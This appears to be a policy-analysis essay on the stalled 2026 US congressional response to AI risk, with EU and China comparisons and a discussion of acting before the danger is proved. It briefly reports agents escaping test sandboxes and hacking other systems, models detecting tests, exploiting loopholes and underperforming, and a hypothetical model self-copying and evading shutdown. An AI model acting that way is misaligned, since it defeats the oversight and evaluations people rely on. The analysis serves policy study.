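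Nobody outside the negotiations had seen the bill with the best chance of passing. Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that senators were considering a "duty of care" that would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

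On 16 September John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block by objecting. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Mark Warner of Virginia tried the same shortcut for his own bill on 29 September, and Cruz objected. Warner's bill would have required developers to give a new safety board access to each model at least 45 days before release. It would also have required them to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they were an imminent threat to national security.

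Neither failure is good evidence of what most senators wanted. Suppose that each of the 100 senators had only a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that none of them would object is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%,

so even an extremely popular bill would usually fail. The normal route takes 60 votes and several days of the Senate's time, and only the majority leader can readily provide the time.

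### What stopped them

When Coxon resigned, Congress had little working time left before the election on 3 November. The House would sit for four more days and then leave for six weeks. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, cited other priorities and the shortage of time. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Kennedy told them that passing a fuller AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

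But Congress can move quickly when its leaders want it to. In 2022 it passed its first big gun-safety law in decades a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. In September 2026 its leaders did not want to move quickly on AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He called the fears of extinction overstated and warned that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. He did take up a bill on data centres that month. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published as the Senate began its last week, described a fairly weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation that could plausibly pass before the election.

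Trump made it easier for Republican leaders to wait. On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Few Republican leaders would want to spend the last days before an election passing a law their own president had ridiculed.

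Instead Trump invited the companies to the White House. On 29 September he and the heads of the leading firms signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The standards were voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing the largest share sales in history would restrain themselves.

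Supporters of legislation also disagreed with one another, above all about state laws. Cruz wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Some safety advocates disliked the Obernolte–Trahan bill for the same reason, since a weak federal law might have cancelled California's 2025 law on the most powerful models. Cloning bills had failed in a similar way, when people who wanted a ban preferred no law to one they disagreed with.

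On the morning of 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill. The Senate had had momentum 19 days earlier. Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill before the lame-duck session and that he was "frustrated by that".

Cruz's frustration may have been sincere, but he helped cause the delay by blocking Warner's bill that same day. He thought the bill gave the Commerce Department too much power, and he preferred a role for independent judges. These disagreements about how to regulate were real, but party leaders could probably have settled them if they had been determined to pass something, as European negotiators settled theirs in December 2023.

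Democrats kept pressing the issue in the autumn. In October they asked the White House for the August framework, which was still secret (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and Cantwell's plan for catastrophic risks. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. In early December Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) also describes Democrats' ambitions.

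### Beijing and Brussels

Trump was more willing to discuss limits on AI with China than with Congress. After a summit in September, his government announced a dialogue on AI with Beijing and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. He met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

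These promises are even weaker than the companies' commitment, because nobody has published what they require. The dialogue may still matter, because Johnson's main argument against slowing down was that China would not, and an agreement that each country could verify would weaken that argument. It is unclear whether the public alarm influenced the talks, since governments usually prepare summits long in advance.

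The European Commission had the AI Act to enforce. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and the agents were still in testing. If they are right, the law does not cover testing, where the most worrying incidents so far have occurred.

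Even so, the Commission was preparing investigations about five months after the breaches, while American senators were still discussing who should have the power to investigate. Europeans had been no more alarmed than Americans that autumn, but their governments had started writing the law five years earlier.

### How well the theories fit

Kingdon's theory fits Congress in 2026 best. Lawmakers were worried about the problem and had proposals ready, but the president and the party leaders were opposed. Anyone applying the theory on 8 September could have forecast from the House's calendar and Trump's record on regulation that no law would pass before the election. The theory also gives a reason to watch January 2027, because a new Congress regularly opens a policy window.

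The theory also explains how concern about ChatGPT affected European law. Kingdon observed that people attach their proposals to whatever bill is already moving, and the AI Act was moving in 2023. The theory explains the American result that year less well. Biden was sympathetic and the public was worried, but members of Congress had only begun to write detailed proposals, so he acted without Congress. A critic could object that somebody can find a missing stream after any failure. That objection is much stronger for 2023, when it is debatable which stream Congress lacked, than for 2026.

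Downs's cycle fits American leaders' behavior after 2023 fairly well. They were enthusiastic for about a year, then talked mainly about costs and competition, and Trump revoked the one binding rule. The institutes survived under new names, as Downs would have expected, and several of the proposals of 2026 would have given new powers to the Commerce Department, where the American institute's researchers work. But the cycle does not fit the public, whose concern stayed at its new level in Pew's polls, or the world's legislators, who mentioned AI more often in 2024 than in 2023. In 2026 the stages did not come in order, as Johnson was warning about the cost of slowing down within a week of Coxon's resignation, while other members of Congress were still announcing bills.

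These two episodes give the least support to Baumgartner and Jones's theory, though two episodes are a poor test of a theory about change over decades. American federal policy barely moved, which they would call equilibrium, but a simpler theory of inertia would predict the same. European officials changed policy a great deal, but they did so in stages over more than five years.

One detail from September does fit Baumgartner and Jones's account. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI, and some House members privately resented a similar proposal from Ted Lieu because the new panel might take subjects away from existing committees. Baumgartner and Jones would expect people who control a policy to resist in this way, and they would expect larger changes if the House creates the committee anyway.

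By Birkland's definition, nothing in 2023 was a focusing event. ChatGPT was a product that people enjoyed, and the open letters were arguments. The breaches of July 2026 come much closer to the definition, because they were sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could follow. Yet the rush of calls in Congress came two months later, after Coxon's resignation, which harmed nobody. This fits Birkland's theory if the breaches supplied the evidence and the resignation gave people a reason to talk about it. The letter from Hawley and Blumenthal supports that reading, but the delay remains unexplained. It is also too soon to conclude that the breaches failed to produce legislation. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and 17 months from July 2026 is December 2027.

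## Whether to regulate before the danger is proved

In September 2026 members of Congress heard warnings from people who build AI, but nobody could show them a catastrophe that AI had already caused. Some people think governments should act before there is proof. Others would wait for better evidence and make society more resilient in the meantime. Still others would pass laws now that take effect only when AI can do something dangerous. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and about how much warning there would be, which can matter just as much.

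### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). He set out this dilemma of control in a 1980 book. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells the book's main example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too.

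Collingridge thought attempts to predict a technology's effects were doomed. He therefore advised making decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, although people often cite his dilemma as a reason to regulate early. Applied to AI, his advice would favour a law that expires after a few years unless legislators renew it.

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution they did not expect. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because a technology's effects can be partly predictable. The effects of the electric car were much easier to predict in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908. AI in 2026 was somewhere in between. Agents had already broken into outside computer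 systems, so governments knew something about that danger, but they knew very little about what a machine better than every human expert would do.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy.

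Waiting does not always produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 several companies had no proof that their new models were dangerous, but added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is a much lower bar for acting than proof of danger.

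A law can also produce the missing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI researchers from many countries, recommends that governments get leading developers to report information that researchers can use to study the risks. California's 2025 law already requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents. Such rules do little damage if the danger turns out to be imaginary. They directly prevent little harm, but the information developers report can show whether stricter rules are necessary. Similarly, precautions on gene splicing came first, and later experiments justified relaxing them.

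### How much warning is enough

A simple rule shows when a government should act without waiting for more evidence. Acting now pays if

C < p × U,

where C is the cost of acting now, p is the probability of the harm, and U is the part of the loss that later action could not prevent. The rule resembles the earlier test for preparing, p × L > C, but it leaves out any loss that a government could still prevent by acting later.

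Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1,000 billion. A law passed today would prevent the whole loss but cost $20 billion in enforcement and lost business. A law passed later, in a hurry, would prevent $900 billion of the loss if it took effect before the disaster, but only $200 billion if it took effect afterwards.

| When clear warning signs appear | Time needed to legislate | U | p × U | Better choice |
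|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years before the disaster | 2 years | $100 billion | $5 billion | wait |
| 1 year before the disaster | 2 years | $800 billion | $40 billion | act now |
| 1 year before the disaster | 6 months, with a bill ready | $100 billion | $5 billion | wait, and keep the bill ready |

The probability of disaster is 5% in every row. Two people who agree on this probability can therefore still disagree about whether to legislate, because only one of them expects the warning signs to come early enough.

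In practice nobody knows when the signs will come. If q is the chance that they come early enough for a two-year process, then p × U averages 40 − 35q billion dollars. This exceeds the $20 billion cost of acting when q is below about 57%, so with these numbers a government should wait only if it thinks a timely warning is somewhat more likely than not. The calculation leaves out the cost of the later law, and including it would slightly strengthen the case for acting now.

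Yudkowsky would presumably put q near zero for AGI, since he expects no sign that people will accept as an alarm. Others think forecasters underestimate how strongly people react to a danger they can see. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, says its writer failed to foresee that ChatGPT would make people take AI risk seriously. With more foresight, it says, people could have started earlier on linking safety tests to an industry-wide slowdown. A commenter calls this kind of underestimation "sleepwalk bias".

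The public reaction of September 2026 supports the commenter's view. But a warning is useful only if legislators act on it in time, and that month's Senate talks stalled within weeks. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply more than four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. A government that expects to be that slow needs either very early warning of a danger or a law already in place.

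### Waiting and building resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more optimistic about how much time there will be. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations can change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. They would study how to make drug testing faster and more efficient, rather than assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles or that the present system can't change.

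Kapoor and colleagues think some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its leaders' mistake. Both groups assume that a sufficiently capable system will transform society whatever anyone else does, so the critics conclude that slowing AI is the main way to stay safe. Kapoor and colleagues prefer a range of defences, and say the most neglected is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content, and building institutions that can respond to new threats.

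Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change now, and they plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of AI that improves itself. Such tests could raise q, the chance of a timely warning. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. But METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, which suggests that AI could speed up research a great deal before it can write a good paper alone.

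The best argument for resilience is that it protects against several dangers at once. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is safer from criminals, AI agents and power cuts. The cost then only has to be less than the sum of the benefits,

C < p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + p₃U₃,

so the measure can be worth buying even if each danger alone is too unlikely to justify it. It also remains useful if the warnings about AI prove false.

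Resilience can help prevent extinction only by stopping a smaller disaster from growing, because nobody recovers from extinction. Resilience also depends on organisations that change slowly. If hospitals and power companies take years to adopt AI, they will probably take years to improve their defences, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out.

Resilience may also be less neglected than it was. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what the foundation calls societal resilience, and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. But more funding commitments and public interest don't necessarily mean that any particular hospital is better protected.

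### Rules that take effect when a capability appears

Legislators who disagree about when AI will become dangerous could still agree on what to do when it does. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the "if-then commitments" that some developers have adopted, under which a company must take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for halting further development of a model that reaches its "critical" level until the safeguards meet a set standard.

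A law of this kind doesn't depend on a forecast. It should also appeal to sceptics, because someone who thinks the capability is fifty years away expects the law to impose almost no burden until then. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts anyone above it under more scrutiny. If the quantity is a poor guide to danger, the rule will apply to the wrong models.

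Governments have mostly used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and Biden's executive order used 10²⁶. This figure is convenient because a company can estimate it before training, but it misses a lot. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold imposes duties based on the computation a model uses when it runs. A company could therefore get much more out of a model by letting it think longer, or by running thousands of copies together, without crossing any legal threshold.

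Developers also need less training computation than regulators expected. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's threshold would have missed these models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing centres. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's most powerful models may have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

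Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on limits for a model's loss, the score for how badly it predicts text, and not pass a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees problems with this one. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

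Testing directly for the dangerous ability avoids these stand-ins, but companies then need to agree on the tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026 on TLO, a simulated cyberattack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, so OpenAI put the model in a higher risk category and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but triggered no commitment under Anthropic's safety policy, which had no threshold for hacking. Mythos Preview therefore faced a weaker formal rule despite its higher score, though Anthropic was free to take precautions anyway. A law could set one threshold for both companies and name an independent tester. The law would still fail if a model detected the test and performed below its ability, or if a model did damage before anyone had tested it.

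### Bills and plans kept ready

A trigger also achieves nothing if nobody is ready to respond. Mengesha and colleagues ask what would happen if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, a government can work out today who would detect it, which agency would take charge and whether the law would allow a shutdown. Ordinary risk planning tends to miss such cases. Britain's national security assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

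They tried out a method for choosing preparations. They invented a range of AI crises, rated how useful various government powers would be in each, and ranked the powers under different rules, such as favouring those that help in most futures or in the very worst ones. The powers to mobilise institutions quickly and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. This is only an illustration, because the team rated 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice. If the result holds up, governments could begin preparing before they agree on p.

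Legislators can prepare in the same way by working out the details of a bill before the next policy window opens. The senators negotiating in September had only a few weeks to settle their disagreements. Disagreements would be easier to settle in a quiet year, though legislators have less reason to try then. Others are preparing for diplomacy. In AI Frontiers, an online magazine, Felix Choussat argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown by giving auditors full access to the major AI companies, without waiting for new technology to detect cheating.

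A bill drafted before a crisis may not fit it, as the EU found with general-purpose models, but amending a bill is much faster than writing a new one.

### Estimating the cost of a disaster beforehand

Few people have tried to estimate L or U for AI, because insurers normally work from past losses and there has been no AI catastrophe. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. Daniel Carpenter is a professor of government at Harvard who studies regulation.

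After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a programme to share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers. Once a year the Treasury sends insurers a "data call" that describes an imaginary attack, and all but the smallest insurers must take part. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a weekday morning, and the description includes the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers work out what they would pay for damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers. An outside firm adds up the answers and gives the Treasury the anonymous totals. In one modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

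Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI disasters, such as a financial collapse or a massive cyberattack. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Suppose the nuclear attack has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a figure invented for illustration. The expected loss is then $240 million a year, so a $7 million exercise would pay for itself if it led to free precautions that cut the loss by 3%. Precautions usually cost something, so they would have to cut the loss by more than that, but the expected loss is large enough to allow for it.

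The main weakness of the proposal is that a data call estimates the loss from an attack but not its probability, because insurers answer as if the attack had happened. In an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggested that one group should write scenarios and a separate group of underwriters should estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. They admit that many AI disasters are ones nobody has imagined yet, and that people tend to expect only what has happened before. Writing more scenarios reduces the number of unimagined disasters, but nobody can tell how many remain.

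Insurers may also be unwilling to guess. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers backing away from AI risks. A data call, though, would not require them to sell any policies. Carpenter and colleagues add that much of the damage would be familiar, since a blackout costs a hospital the same amount whether an AI or a storm caused it.

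They also expect the exercise to calm people who exaggerate the danger, because underwriters would give little weight to implausible stories. That seems right if the underwriters publish probabilities. A headline saying that an AI disaster could cost $240 billion, without giving the probability, would probably have the opposite effect.

### False alarms

Someone who warns of a disaster that does not come may find that people ignore the next warning. The senior Democrat who doubted Coxon in September made this point about extreme predictions. The decision rule can include this cost. If K is the damage that a false alarm does to later warnings, acting now pays only if

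C + (1 − p) × K < p × U.

In the example with one year's warning and two years to legislate, C is $20 billion and p × U is $40 billion. Acting now remains the better choice unless K is more than about $21 billion. Nobody has measured K for AI, so critics cannot assume it is that large.

Early laws can also target the wrong risk, as the American internet law of 1996 did by concentrating on indecency. Other preparations can have the same problem. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios in a set of national planning exercises were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of what the country needed.

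In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, makes a similar complaint about the coverage of AI that September. He accepts that AI agents can hack their way out of containment, but thinks journalists rely on science-fiction scenarios that frighten people without pointing to realistic policies. His objection is weaker against scenarios as specific as the Treasury's, which name the buildings and services that would fail and so suggest what to protect. A government can also guard against its own preoccupations by choosing scenarios systematically. For each type of threat, Mengesha and colleagues took three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations.

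People who give warnings have a good reply to the charge of lost credibility, provided they stated a probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe within ten years and a sceptic gives 1%. If the ten years pass safely, the forecaster had given that result a 90% chance and the sceptic 99%. The evidence favours the sceptic by a ratio of only

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1,

so somebody who had trusted the two equally should now trust the sceptic slightly more, by about 52% to 48%. Had the forecaster said 90%, the ratio would have been 9.9 and the miss would have been very damaging. A miss should therefore cost forecasters credibility in proportion to how confident they were.

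The reply does not excuse an endless series of misses. If someone gives each of fifty unrelated disasters a 10% chance, and those forecasts are right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The reply also doesn't help people who give a date without a probability, as Coxon did. If 2031 began without a disaster, that would not refute Coxon's warning about what could happen this decade, but many people would treat it as if it did.

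Forecasts of extinction have the additional problem that people can score them only if they turn out wrong, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Forecasters who want to be judged fairly should also give probabilities for smaller events that would come first, such as an AI agent copying itself to outside computers and avoiding shutdown for a month.
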